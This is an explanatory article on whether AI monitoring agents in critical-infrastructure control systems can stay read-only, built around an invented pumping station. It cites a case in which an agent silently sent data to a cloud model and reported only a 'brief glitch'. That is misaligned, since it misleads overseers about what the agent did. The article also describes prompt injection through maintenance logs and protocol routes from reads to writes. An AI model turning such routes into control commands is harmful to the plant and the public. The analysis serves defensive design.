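# Read-only access for AI monitoring agents in critical infrastructure, and how it can turn into control

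## What a monitoring agent reads and what a control command does

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that measure or control physical equipment. Waterworks, power grids, factories and railways run on it. Human operators have long monitored this equipment on screens, and AI systems now monitor it too. A monitoring agent, usually a language model with software tools, reads plant data and reports on it, for instance by warning that a pump bearing is wearing out. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), described AI agents in general as increasingly common in mission-critical environments.

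Plant owners often give a monitoring agent read-only access, which lets it read measurements but not send commands. However, reading and commanding share much of the same equipment. For example, the server that collects a tank's level is often the one that sends the pumps their targets. Whether a read-only agent can gain control depends on how this equipment is connected.

### A fictional pumping station

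The example used from here on is an invented small pumping station that lifts drinking water into a storage tank, which must stay between 30% and 80% full. The station has two variable-speed pumps and one programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that repeatedly reads sensors, runs its control program and drives equipment. Its control system has 400 tags, which are named values such as the tank's current level, the level the controller is aiming for, the speed of pump 1 or the temperature of a bearing.

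Software samples every tag once a second, producing about 34.6 million values a day. Nobody will read them all, so the utility that owns the station asks an agent to go through them and predict pump failures.

### From the sensor to the agent

Suppose the tank is 62% full. A level sensor turns the height of the water into an electrical signal, which a wire carries to an input module on the PLC. The PLC converts the signal to a number and immediately uses it to set the pumps' speed.

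The same number also goes to the SCADA server. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) is software that operators use to watch and command equipment, often across many sites. The server polls the PLC, meaning it requests the current values at fixed intervals. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives intervals of 5 and 60 seconds as examples; the fictional station's server polls every second. The reading appears on the operator's screen, and a copy goes to the historian, a database that stores time-stamped measurements. The agent's software queries the historian and gets back a tag name, a time and the value 62.

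By then the reading is a copy of a copy, at least a little out of date. The delay hardly matters for predicting the failure of a bearing that wears out over weeks. It does matter that the agent's query ended at the historian and never reached the PLC, because an agent connected to the SCADA server, or to the PLC itself, would get the same 62% over a connection that might also carry a command.

### From the operator's screen to the pump

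The basic unit of automatic control is what NIST calls a control loop. A sensor measures some property of a physical process. A controller compares the measurement with a target value, called the setpoint, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, a breaker or a motor, applies the correction to the process, and the sensor measures the result.

A PLC runs this loop as a fixed cycle, the scan. *ESBMC-GraphPLC* (2026), a paper on proving PLC programs correct, gives the steps:

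1. The PLC reads all inputs into a block of memory.
2. It runs its program from the first line to the last.
3. It writes the results to the outputs that drive the equipment.
4. It handles communications with other computers, and starts again.

One cycle typically takes between 1 and 100 milliseconds. A related paper, *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026), notes that the PLC takes its snapshot of the inputs once per cycle and holds it constant while the program runs. If a level changes mid-cycle, the program does not use the new value until the next cycle. With a 10-millisecond cycle, the station's PLC runs its program a hundred times between consecutive readings stored in the historian.

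An operator wants more water in reserve before a hot afternoon and raises the level setpoint from 60% to 70%. The screen sends the new value to the SCADA server, which sends it to the PLC. The PLC stores the value in memory when it handles communications. On the next scan, the program compares the measured level of 62% with the new setpoint of 70% and calculates a higher pump speed. The output sends that speed to the pump's drive, which turns the motor faster, and the tank fills over the next hour.

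The operator's message was a control command, which is a message that changes what equipment does. Control commands include changes to a setpoint, a mode or a control program. Switching a pump from automatic to manual, for example, changes its mode. Changes to the program usually come from an engineering workstation, a computer with the PLC maker's programming software. NIST advises keeping a PLC's key switch in the "Run" position except during programming.

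Some messages that a PLC accepts have no such effect. If someone writes a new speed for pump 1 directly into the PLC's memory, the program may overwrite it a few milliseconds later with a value it has calculated itself. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI agents can turn access to a PLC into lasting physical harm, gives this as one reason an accepted write may achieve nothing. Another is that the process may not depend on the value written.

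The tags most worth protecting are therefore often those that the program reads but does not calculate, especially setpoints and modes. They are among the same 400 tags as the measurements, and the agent has good reason to read them, since a pump running at full speed means something different if the setpoint has just gone up. Software commonly uses the same address to read a setpoint and to write it, so a list of the tags an agent may see does not determine which ones it may change. Zhou and colleagues note that this address is a name on one make of PLC and a numbered register on another.

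### The layers of a plant network

Engineers commonly describe where this equipment sits by using the Purdue model, which Theodore Williams and an industry consortium at Purdue University developed in the 1990s. It sorts a company's devices and networks into levels, from 0 at the physical process to 5 at the top of the business. The version below comes from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, including CISA. The third column adds the fictional station.

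| Level | What is there | At the station | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Level sensor, pumps and their drives | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC | Small pre-trained models that flag anomalies |
| 2 | Local supervision | SCADA server and operator's screen | Models that spot early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision | Historian | Models that predict maintenance needs from stored data |
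| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Maintenance planning, and the agent | Language models and agents, in some cases on exported plant data |

Firewalls can enforce the separation between levels. NIST recommends rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so that a device at level 4 cannot communicate directly with anything at levels 2, 1 or 0. Many companies also place a buffer network, called a demilitarised zone (DMZ), between the office and plant networks so that no traffic passes directly between them. In this layout, the station's agent would run at level 4 and read a copy of the historian's data in the DMZ.

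Some newer products do not fit that layout. Inductive Automation (2025), which makes the SCADA platform Ignition, announced a module that would give AI systems access to tag data, databases and configuration management, with release planned for 2026. The agent would connect to the SCADA software itself, and configuration management goes well beyond reading. In October 2026 Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced agents that run close to plant operations, partly so that operators keep more control over sensitive data, according to Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents*. The trade-off is that keeping the data on site can mean keeping the agent nearer to the controllers.

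### Models that predict and agents that call tools

Plants used AI before language models existed, and CISA notes that statistical models and machine learning have been part of infrastructure engineering for many years. A predictive model for the pumping station would take a month of vibration, temperature and motor-current readings and calculate the probability that the pump fails within 30 days. The prediction can be wrong, and CISA gives the example of a faulty prediction that leads a company to replace equipment too early. But engineers decide in advance which data the model receives and where its output goes, and the model has no way to request data or actions.

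An agent built on a language model works differently. Zhou and colleagues describe its parts as a model, a prompt, a set of tools, a program called the runner, and the visible history so far. A tool is a function the runner can carry out for the model, such as a database query. On each turn the model selects one action, and the runner checks it, carries it out and returns the result. The model then uses that result to select its next action. At the station the agent might first search for tags about pump 2, then fetch its vibration history, find a jump on Tuesday, look up the maintenance log for that day and write a warning. It might also use the predictive model as one of its tools. Nobody wrote that sequence beforehand, and the same request could produce a different one on another day, because developers usually build some randomness into a language model's output.

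Some agents also have memory, plan their work, and can create sub-agents for parts of a task. Six national agencies cover these systems in agentic AI guidance that TechInformed reported on in May 2026.

When assessing access, an engineer can work out what a predictive model can do from its inputs and outputs, but for an agent has to consider everything its tools can reach when used in any order and combination.

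Commercial products already range from giving advice to taking action. In 2026, the control-system maker Emerson introduced five agents for power and water plants, including a predictive maintenance agent much like the fictional station's. Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* describes them as monitoring continuously in the background and recommending what to do. The agents from Schneider Electric and its partners are meant to "recommend or initiate corrective actions", according to Chemical Processing. An agent that initiates these actions is a controller as well as a monitor. The companies do, however, also want to keep staff in control of critical decisions.

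### Exact meanings of read-only access and escalation

Read-only access lets an agent obtain data but gives it no means of changing the plant, its controllers or their settings. An agent that could change a setpoint does not have read-only access, even if it has never done so. Settings include alarm thresholds, because changing one can hide a fault from the operator even though the pumps keep running as before. An agent with read-only access can still send a report to the maintenance team, because the report by itself changes nothing in the plant.

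Escalation is any change or event that gives an agent meant only to observe the ability to cause a control command, whether or not a command ever follows. It can happen without an attacker or a misbehaving model. For example, if an administrator gives the agent's login an operator's rights to get a report working, that is escalation, even if the agent continues only to read bearing temperatures. The definition also covers an agent that can get another program to send the command.

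The distinction between monitoring and control is less clear when people act on what the agent reports. NIST observes that a monitoring system usually has no direct connection from sensors to actuators, yet its purpose is for someone to eventually act on what it detects. If an operator reads the agent's warning, checks the pump and switches to the other one, the operator has made a decision and the monitoring has worked as intended. But an operator who approves whatever the agent proposes is closer to being part of its output path.

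### Four things that "read-only" can describe

Vendors and engineers use "read-only" to describe limits in four places: the agent's instructions, its tools, its account, or the physical path between it and the plant. To see how much these limits differ, suppose the station's agent, for whatever reason, produces a request to set the speed of pump 2 to zero.

If the only limit is a line in the agent's prompt telling it to change nothing, nothing else blocks a control command when the agent fails to follow that line. Good instructions are useful because they make such commands rarer, but they don't limit what a command can do once the agent sends it. They are also vulnerable to prompt injection, which is text placed in an AI system's input that the system wrongly treats as an instruction. This text could be as simple as a comment in a maintenance log.

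If the limit is in the tools, the runner has no function for writing a pump speed, and the request returns an error message. How reliable this limit is depends on the software. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data, lets the supplier of a tool label it as read-only, but the label is only a hint. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog warns that a server can apply this label to a tool that deletes files.

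A read-only setting is better than a read-only label, but someone can change it. Socket's *ignition-mcp* page lists a third-party package that gives an AI assistant 43 tools for the Ignition platform, including ones that write tags. The package is read-only by default, and each kind of write needs an explicit opt-in. That default is sensible because many users won't turn on a read-only mode themselves. The Model Context Protocol blog reports that only about 17% of users turn on the comparable mode that GitHub offers. Still, the code for writing is installed, and a configuration change can enable it. A tool that runs arbitrary programs weakens the limit further, because the agent could write its own function for sending the request.

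If the limit is on the agent's account, a control request may well reach the SCADA server. The server then checks the agent's login and rejects the request, whichever tool produced it, because the login only has permission to read. This protection lasts as long as the server checks permissions, the account's rights stay narrow, and the agent has no other login to use. The last condition can be hard to meet because OT sites may share credentials, as NIST mentions, and a login shared with an operator carries the operator's rights.

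With a limit in the physical path, no connection can carry the request from the agent to the plant, whatever the model produced and whatever rights its account has. One way to build this is a data diode, hardware that physically lets data travel in only one direction. A physical limit is the strongest of the four, but it covers only the path where it is installed. If a forgotten maintenance connection bypassed the diode, the station would again rely on limits in accounts and tools.

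Official guidance does not always make clear which limit it means. CISA gives the example of monitoring a predictive maintenance system "with read-only access to OT data output", which could describe either a restricted account or a one-way link. Elsewhere in the same guidance, the agencies prefer designs that push data out of the plant and give the AI system no persistent inbound access. Anyone told that an agent is read-only can ask which of the model, the runner, the server or the cable would block the request to stop pump 2.

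## Deciding whether an agent should only observe

A utility that installs a monitoring agent has to decide how much authority to give it, meaning what the agent may cause to happen in the plant. The table describes five levels of authority, using the example of a worn bearing in pump 2 at the fictional pumping station.

| Level | What the agent does | At the station |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Reads data and displays what it finds | It plots the rising vibration of pump 2 |
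| Advise | Recommends an action, which a person carries out separately | It recommends switching to pump 1, and the operator does so on the SCADA screen |
| Propose for approval | Prepares a command, which software sends once a person approves | It prepares the switch, and the operator presses "approve" |
| Act within limits | Sends commands itself, inside fixed bounds | It may slow pump 2 to 70% of full speed but cannot stop it |
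| Act freely | Sends any command the equipment accepts | It stops pump 2, starts pump 1 and changes the level setpoint |

Read-only access fits only the first two levels. An agent that can propose commands for approval has a connection that can carry them to the pump, and only the operator's approval stops them. When an agent gives advice instead, the operator enters the command on the SCADA screen under their own login, and the agent has no way to send it itself. The two arrangements may look much alike on screen, since the operator reads nearly the same sentence in both.

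Most agents in industry only observe and advise. *Agentic AI in OT* (Krans and Idzikowski, 2026) describes a progression from monitoring through recommendation to autonomy, and puts most industrial deployments in the earliest phase. In its typical example, an agent finds that a machine's failures follow the number of cycles it has run rather than the time elapsed. The agent recommends changing the maintenance schedule to match, and an operator reviews the evidence and decides. Both authors work for a company that builds and integrates control systems, so they have little reason to understate how far the technology has spread.

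Electric utilities do not yet have a shared scale for making this decision. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, is developing a framework that will cover autonomy levels, guardrails and tiers of use, according to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*. More than 25 organisations have joined as founding members, including the grid operators PJM and MISO. Robert Piascik, chief information officer of the New York Power Authority, also a member, said utilities need evidence-based ways to evaluate AI as its capabilities advance.

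### Why most agents stop at advice

The plainest reason to let an agent only observe is that some physical harm cannot be undone. Users can usually reverse a mistake in office software, but restoring yesterday's setpoint at the pumping station does not put back the water that overflowed. A pump that stops suddenly can also cause a pressure surge that bursts the pipe. Even a security measure can do damage. MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure* quotes Walid Dimachkie, a product manager at the security company Appgate, as saying in December 2026 that operators cannot let automatic remediation run by itself because it might interrupt the clean water going to a military base.

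An AI agent can be too slow for the equipment it helps control and too fast for the person supervising it. If a language model takes five seconds to choose an action, a PLC with a 10-millisecond cycle runs its program 500 times in the meantime, on readings the model has not seen. CISA notes that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of OT, and that this matters more when the system takes an active part in control. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

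Models also make mistakes. A language model can hallucinate a plausible but false reading or explanation. A predictive model can drift. If the utility fits a new impeller to pump 2, for example, a model trained on the old vibration data becomes less accurate. Unusual conditions are especially difficult. Krans and Idzikowski point out that models that perform reliably in the normal operating range can break down at physical extremes. If a tank has never overflowed, there is no data from it to train a model on overflows.

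After an incident, engineers can read a PLC's program and find the condition that stopped the pump. An agent's log shows which tools it called and what text it produced, but it may not explain why the agent stopped the pump instead of waiting. The supplier may also have changed the model since the incident. Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that advises utilities on US grid rules, says in *AI Change Management for Utilities* that a supplier's update can change how an AI tool behaves without changing the configuration baseline those rules require, so the utility's own change process may miss it.

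Safety certification is harder still. The lowest of the four ratings in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety functions, permits fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours on average for a function in continuous use. To support that figure by testing alone, an engineer would need about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure. If failures really occurred once per 100,000 hours, the chance of seeing none in that time would be e^(−300,000/100,000), or about 5%. The test would take 34 years at one station or four months at a hundred identical ones, and an update to the model could restart the count. Makers of conventional safety systems rely heavily on analysing the design itself, but nobody can yet analyse a large language model that thoroughly. CISA adds that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT.

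### What false alarms cost

Suppose the station's agent judges once a minute whether a pump is failing. That makes 60 × 24 × 365 = 525,600 judgements a year. Suppose also that its false-positive rate is 0.1%, meaning that it raises an alarm on one in a thousand judgements of healthy pumps. It will then raise about 526 false alarms a year. If the pumps develop four real faults a year and the agent catches all of them, the share of alarms that are true is:

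4 ÷ (4 + 526) ≈ 0.75%

An agent that judges healthy pumps correctly 99.9% of the time is still wrong in more than 99% of its alarms, because real faults are so rare that false alarms during healthy minutes far outnumber them. Getting better at detecting real faults would not help, since the calculation already assumes that the agent misses none. For half the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 131,000.

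An easier option is to have the agent judge less often. If it makes one judgement an hour with the same error rate, it raises about 9 false alarms a year, and nearly a third of its alarms are true. Hourly checks are frequent enough for a bearing that wears out over weeks.

Another remedy is to raise an alarm only after three bad judgements in a row. This won't cut the false-positive rate to one in a billion, as it would if errors were independent, because in practice a loose vibration sensor still gives bad readings a minute later. Because errors cluster, 526 false judgements may also cause fewer than 526 interruptions. If they came in runs of 20, the operator would face about 26 false episodes a year, and roughly one episode in eight would be a real fault. An engineer can find out how errors cluster by running the agent on a few months of stored data.

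What a false alarm costs depends on what it sets off. Take the simple case of 526 separate alarms:

- **A message:** If someone needs five minutes to check each one, the utility spends about 44 hours a year, or 11 hours for every real fault found. That could well be worthwhile if it saves a pump.
- **A pump stop:** If each alarm stops a pump for half an hour while someone checks it, the station has a needless stop about every 17 hours and loses 263 hours of pumping a year. Each restart strains the motor and the pipework. On most days the second pump can cover the gap, but in a heatwave that needs both pumps, the tank level falls.

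Connecting an existing alarm to a pump's stop command doesn't change the agent's accuracy, but a false alarm can then stop the pump. A utility that makes this connection therefore needs a far lower false-positive rate than the one it accepted when the alarm only sent messages.

An agent that only sends messages can still contribute to mistakes, because an operator who has checked a hundred false alarms in a row has good reason to skim the next, which may be real. CISA warns that alarm errors distract operators and can lead to further human error, and it advises owners to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of true positives. In CISA's fictional example of an AI system that predicts generator failures, false alarms have to be rare, and alarms have to include enough context for someone to act on them.

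### The December 2025 guidance

The most complete official advice on these questions is the December 2025 guidance from CISA and eight partner agencies. It has four principles: understand AI, consider whether to use it in operational technology (OT), set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes.

The agencies discuss the business case early, advising owners to check whether an established technology already meets the need before they turn to something newer and more complex. The US National Security Agency, one of the nine agencies, says in its own summary that owners should integrate AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks.

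The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They define safety as physical safety, so the statement covers decisions that people's health or the soundness of equipment depends on. A model that decided whether chlorine levels were safe enough to keep supplying a town would be making a safety decision, while one that suggested a date for replacing a bearing usually would not. The statement leaves room for language models to read logs, summarise alarms or plan maintenance.

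The agencies use softer wording for active control. They say owners should "limit" it where no human is in the loop, citing safety concerns and delays. For a more passive system, they suggest passing its recommendations through the plant's existing process for approving changes. They also accept that some AI will actively update control logic, and ask for points at which a person steps in, triggered by a safety threshold, a second sensor or a change in the equipment's state.

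They also want owners to set thresholds below which the plant reverts to non-AI systems, and to plan how to bypass or replace an AI system that fails. Owners should show that a new system works on test equipment before using it in production. Humans remain responsible for safety throughout.

The guidance includes read-only access in one example but never makes it a general rule, and the agencies state that all actions under the guidance are voluntary. They want operators to understand a system well enough to take part in its decisions, but they don't estimate how many alarms or approvals one person can handle properly. The calculation above suggests that this limit often determines whether oversight works.

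### What the law requires

The US grid rules and the EU's AI Act require operators to justify and control a monitoring agent's access, but neither requires that access to be read-only. NIST's guide to OT security has no legal force.

In the United States, section 215 of the Federal Power Act makes reliability standards for the grid enforceable. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) develops and enforces them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) reviews them and can also enforce them, according to FERC's *2025 Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025). The cybersecurity standards among them are called the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. They apply to the bulk electric system, which excludes local distribution, and do not cover waterworks such as the fictional station.

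Any system with access to the computers that run the bulk grid has to meet CIP requirements on access control, change management and vulnerability assessment, according to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026). These requirements apply even to an agent that only reads, and they are hard to meet when the supplier updates the model often.

FERC's auditors addressed access through "super intelligence" tools in their October 2026 report. President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to use that term for artificial intelligence, as ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* explains. The auditors found these tools increasingly embedded in networks covered by the CIP standards. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* reports that utilities generally had the tools under control but differed in how they handled the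 tools' access. The auditors considered that access under the standard that governs who may have access to grid systems and to sensitive information about them. An agent that reads network diagrams but has no access to breakers can therefore still fall under the rules.

The standards do, however, give utilities a reason to prefer read-only agents. NERC classifies a device as a "BES Cyber Asset" (BES means bulk electric system) if its misuse or failure would harm the grid within 15 minutes. An agent that can open a breaker probably meets that test, and a monitoring tool that operators rely on minute by minute might, but an agent that only reads yesterday's data probably does not. An agent that gains new abilities may therefore need a new classification as well as a new approval. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* discusses which updates should reopen each decision. In March 2026,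 FERC also approved CIP-003-11, a standard that strengthens protection for low-impact systems (Federal Register, 2026).

There are fewer rules outside the bulk grid. Mondaq reports that, as of August 2026, no state utility commission had specifically addressed AI in utility operations. Only Arizona's had opened a formal examination, asking electric, gas and water utilities how they use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Coalition Urges CISA to Mandate Federal OT Security* reports that no federal directive sets minimum OT practices for US civilian agencies, and that such a directive would not bind private operators.

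The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by their purpose. It classes a system as high-risk if it is meant to serve as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, among other services. The Act's introductory text gives systems for monitoring water pressure as an example, so an agent can be high-risk even if it sends no commands. An agent that warns of dangerous pressure might qualify, but one that predicts bearing wear for the maintenance department probably would not. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to disregard its output, override it or stop it, and the supplier must design it so that they stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The Act was originally due to apply these duties from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, so an operator needs to check which date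 applies.

Although NIST's guide is not a regulation, auditors and companies' own security programmes often refer to it, as Industrial Defender, a security vendor, points out. NIST released a draft of the fourth revision of its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026) on 21 September and took comments until 30 November. In January, NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) had proposed new or expanded guidance on several technologies, including AI and machine learning. The list of main changes published with the September draft includes neither AI nor read-only access. It emphasises network monitoring, the protection of system management functions and zero trust, an approach that continually verifies every user and device instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network.

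In October 2026 NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach its operator's controls. Their examples include unauthorised manipulation of physical actuators, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The agencies count actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, so these fall outside their definition. A utility that copied the definition into its procedures would need a second category for an agent that stopped a pump because of a comment planted in a maintenance log.

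### The case for keeping AI off OT altogether

Because the law largely leaves the choice to operators, the arguments matter more. The first argument for keeping AI off anything connected to OT is that many operators secure their existing connections poorly. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports recent attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Much of the affected technology should never have been on the internet, had default passwords or none, and was on networks that weren't separated from office networks. A utility that left a default password on a controller would also set up the agent's account.

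Many operators do not know what they have connected. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the US Government Accountability Office found only seven of 22 civilian agencies had fully met a requirement to list their networked OT and similar devices, two years after the lists were due. Without such a list, an engineer cannot work out what an agent could reach. Krans and Idzikowski note that older controllers have limited authentication and no encryption because their makers expected them to run in isolation. An agent that can send messages to such a controller may need nothing more to command it.

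The benefit may be small compared with that risk. A fixed vibration limit in the PLC might detect the same worn bearing a little later, without a new connection.

This is a strong argument against giving an agent a live connection to plant equipment, but a much weaker one against exporting data. If the station copies a day's readings to a separate system over a one-way link, an agent there can look for signs of worn bearings but cannot reach the pumps, even if passwords are weak or stolen. A total ban would also be hard to enforce. According to Krans and Idzikowski, engineers and operators are already trying out AI tools on their own, often without rules from their employers. Staff who have no approved way to analyse plant data with AI may paste it into a public chatbot.

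### The case for letting agents act

However, a warning does little good if nobody acts on it in time. Krans and Idzikowski argue that dashboards rarely drive effective action, because people struggle to connect data from different parts of a plant. In one of their examples, a changed welder creates electrical noise that makes another machine fail now and then. The cause is in the data from the start, but an operator might take a long time to find it.

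Electricity networks offer the best evidence for automatic action. Some can detect a fault, isolate the damaged section and restore power to everyone else without waiting for an operator. T&D World's *75% of Utilities Face 'Higher Operational Risk'* reports that, according to the US Department of Energy, this can halve both the number of customers affected and the total minutes of interruption. In a 2026 survey for S&C Electric, which supplies power equipment, only 12% of utilities had fully deployed this kind of automation. Capital cost was the biggest obstacle for 52% of respondents, so fear of automation was not the main one.

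However, these systems don't need a language model. They can respond to a measured fault by following rules that engineers write and test in advance. Their record is good evidence that automatic action can be worth having, but it provides little evidence about whether an agent should take that action.

Justin Chin of the identity company Ping Identity made a similar argument about speed in security at the event where Dimachkie spoke. According to MeriTalk, he said that traditional controls respond at human speed while attackers move at machine speed, and he proposed a gateway that checks every transaction. A gateway can refuse an attacker's request immediately without starting or stopping a pump.

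How much a utility loses by refusing automatic action depends on how fast the process moves. It loses almost nothing with a bearing that wears out over weeks, since a person has plenty of time to read the agent's advice. A short circuit needs a response within a fraction of a second, which protective relays already provide and a language model could not. The utility loses most on decisions that recur every few minutes or hours. For example, a pumping station could save money by filling its tank when electricity is cheap and letting the level fall at peak times. An agent that adjusted the level setpoint every 15 minutes would make 96 changes a day, or 960 across ten stations, which is too many for one operator to approve carefully.

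An ordinary scheduling program with fixed upper and lower limits could achieve much of the saving expected from giving an agent control, and engineers could test it fully. A read-only agent might help them design it. Much of the benefit of AI's speed doesn't depend on giving it control. Argonne National Laboratory and its partners have an AI model of the power grid that ran calculations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can, according to MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026). Planners can use results like these while operators keep full control of the grid.

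Advice is the sensible level to start with for the fictional station. The agent's task is to predict pump failures, which develop slowly, and its false-alarm rate is too high for automatic stops. If the utility later wants to use the agent to save electricity, that would be a separate task and would need its own justification.

### What an agent can cost without sending a command

Read-only access has its own risks, the first of which is that an attacker could steal the data the agent holds. CISA singles out engineering records such as network diagrams, logic diagrams and lists of equipment, which keep their value to an attacker for years. An agent that explains alarms works better with these documents, so the temptation to supply them is constant. An intruder who stole them from the agent would know which valve to close and which alarm to silence first.

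Live readings can also be sensitive, even though they go out of date quickly. Flows and pressures can reveal when a factory is running, and if a supplier trains a model on them, the model may retain at least their statistical patterns. Gathering readings from many sites into one place also makes that place a better target. CISA advises owners to settle in the contract where the data may go and whether the supplier may train on it, and to ask whether the product can run on site without a constant internet connection. The simplest protection for the station is to share only the data the agent needs. Predicting bearing failures takes vibration, temperature, motor current and pump speed, which are a small part of the 400 tags, and doesn't require a network diagram.

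The other drawback is overreliance, which tends to grow as the agent improves. Imagine that the station's agent correctly predicts six failures in two years. The operator who used to walk round every morning, listening to the pumps and feeling the casings for heat, now goes once a month. Then a seal develops a leak that no sensor measures. The agent reports that all is well, which is accurate for the data it receives. According to CISA, operators who rely too heavily on AI miss what it misses and lose the skills to run the equipment by hand when the AI fails. CISA recommends training staff to check an AI system's output against other evidence, including their own senses. For that reason, the morning round belongs in the station's written procedures, even in years when operators find nothing.

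## Finding every route from reading to commanding

Once the utility has decided that its agent will only observe and advise, an engineer has to check that the agent can do nothing more. The product description is not enough to confirm this, because the agent's access can lead to commands in several ways. Equipment may accept writes over the connection that the agent uses for reading, and a tool may do more than its name suggests. Text in the plant's records may manipulate the agent. Another program may act on the agent's output, or a person may carry out its bad advice. The agent may also try something nobody planned for in order to finish its task.

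### How to list the routes

Security engineers often start from a data-flow diagram, which shows every program, data store and outside party in a system and what passes between them. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) presents one for a robot that gets its plans from a language model in the cloud. The diagram has one boundary around the server that manages the robot's tasks and another around the robot, and the paper identifies six points where trust assumptions change. It also traces three chains of events from an outside input to unsafe movement. The analysis treats the model's output as untrusted advice and never assumes it is correct or safe.

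The same method works for a plant:

1. List everything the agent can reach: its tools, the logins they use, the network addresses they can contact and the files they can write.
2. List every source of text the agent reads, and who can write to each source.
3. Follow each connection and each output to whatever receives it, then to whatever that recipient can reach. Stop only at equipment, at a person, or at something that passes nothing on.
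4. Mark each point where a control command could start.
5. Beside each mark, write what must be true for the command to start, whether that takes an attacker or only a mistake, and what would stop it.
6. Repeat the exercise whenever someone changes the agent, its tools or the plant.

The arrows on the diagram should show requests as well as data. When the agent queries a database, it sends a request before it receives any readings. A single arrow from the plant to the agent leaves out the direction in which a command would travel.

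The agent's own instructions are a poor source for the first step. *PVDetector* (2026), a paper on detecting prompt injection, includes a sample prompt for a factory agent called LineMonitor. The prompt describes the agent as read-only and connected to SCADA software and plant databases. The permissions on those connections depend on their configuration, which the engineer has to look up separately.

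Network drawings can be incomplete too. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of an unsecured radio link that may not appear on any diagram but still forms part of the network's edge. It tells owners to identify all data flows in the OT network and the components that carry them. AI vendors can make this harder. CISA warns that their lack of openness can hide functions that make outside connections or change engineering workflows.

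Some connections exist only when something fails. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, ran language-model agents on a home-automation system with real lights and switches. They sent one agent a 109-kilobyte file of sensor data, which was too large for its local model. The agent's software sent the data to a cloud model instead without notifying anyone, and the agent reported only a "brief glitch". The engineer should therefore ask what takes over when each component on the diagram fails. The list should also include tools that the model's supplier runs because, as Nagaraja and colleagues point out, a cloud service can call outside tools while it prepares an answer, and those calls never pass through the owner's server.

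### Connections that carry both reads and writes

Modbus, a protocol from 1979 that many plants still use, carries reads and writes over the same connection. A code in each message marks it as a read or a write, and the basic protocol has no login. A computer that can read the tank's level from the PLC can therefore usually send it a new setpoint too. An ordinary firewall rule that lets the agent's computer reach the PLC allows both kinds of message, and only a device that inspects each message can block the writes while allowing the reads.

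According to MeriTalk, CISA said in February 2026 that many operators still use older industrial protocols without basic authentication or integrity checks, although secure versions have existed for more than 20 years. One compromise is to "wrap" the old protocol by adding a gateway that authenticates and secures traffic between parts of the network. According to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, wrapping doesn't protect communications beyond the gateway's coverage. An agent on the same part of the network as the PLC could send it messages that never pass through the gateway.

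Connecting the agent to the SCADA server instead of the PLC doesn't necessarily help. The server may hold open sessions to every controller it supervises, and the controllers accept commands that arrive over those sessions. The PLC often can't distinguish a setpoint entered by an operator from one an agent requested through the server. If one server ran ten stations like the fictional one, a single wrong permission could give an agent connected to read one tank control of 20 pumps.

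Message buses can create the same problem. MQTT, a protocol that household devices and some plants use for telemetry, works through a broker, a program that receives messages on named topics and passes them to subscribers. In the home that Zhan and colleagues studied, the agents inherited MQTT from the devices, so the telemetry channel also carried commands. The broker accepted all four of the researchers' test messages: one with no sender, one with a false sender, one that repeated an old command, and one addressed directly to a safety-critical topic. Owners can restrict who may publish on each topic, but the default setup in the study did not. A waterworks is much larger than a home, but the broker accepted the messages because of its configuration, so the same settings should produce the same result there.

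Newer protocols can separate read access from write access. OPC UA, which many brands of industrial equipment support, lets a server set different rights for different users and items. For a read-only interface, the OPC Foundation's *D.2 Read Only Interface* recommends that the server deny writes to all users and mark any method that allows writing as not executable. A method is a function that the server runs on request, such as starting a pump. If the server blocked only writes to tags, an agent could still send commands through methods.

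### Tools that do more than read

An agent calls tools, and software called a connector translates each call into protocol messages. *IndustriConnect* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes prototype connectors for ten industrial protocols, with 130 tools between them. The Modbus connector has 17 tools, including ones that read registers, write them in bulk and change selected bits. A setting on each connector disables writes. In tests against a simulated device, the Modbus connector refused all 30 attempted writes when configured as read-only. The tests used fixed scripts instead of a language model, so they are good evidence that the setting works but don't show much about how an agent would behave.

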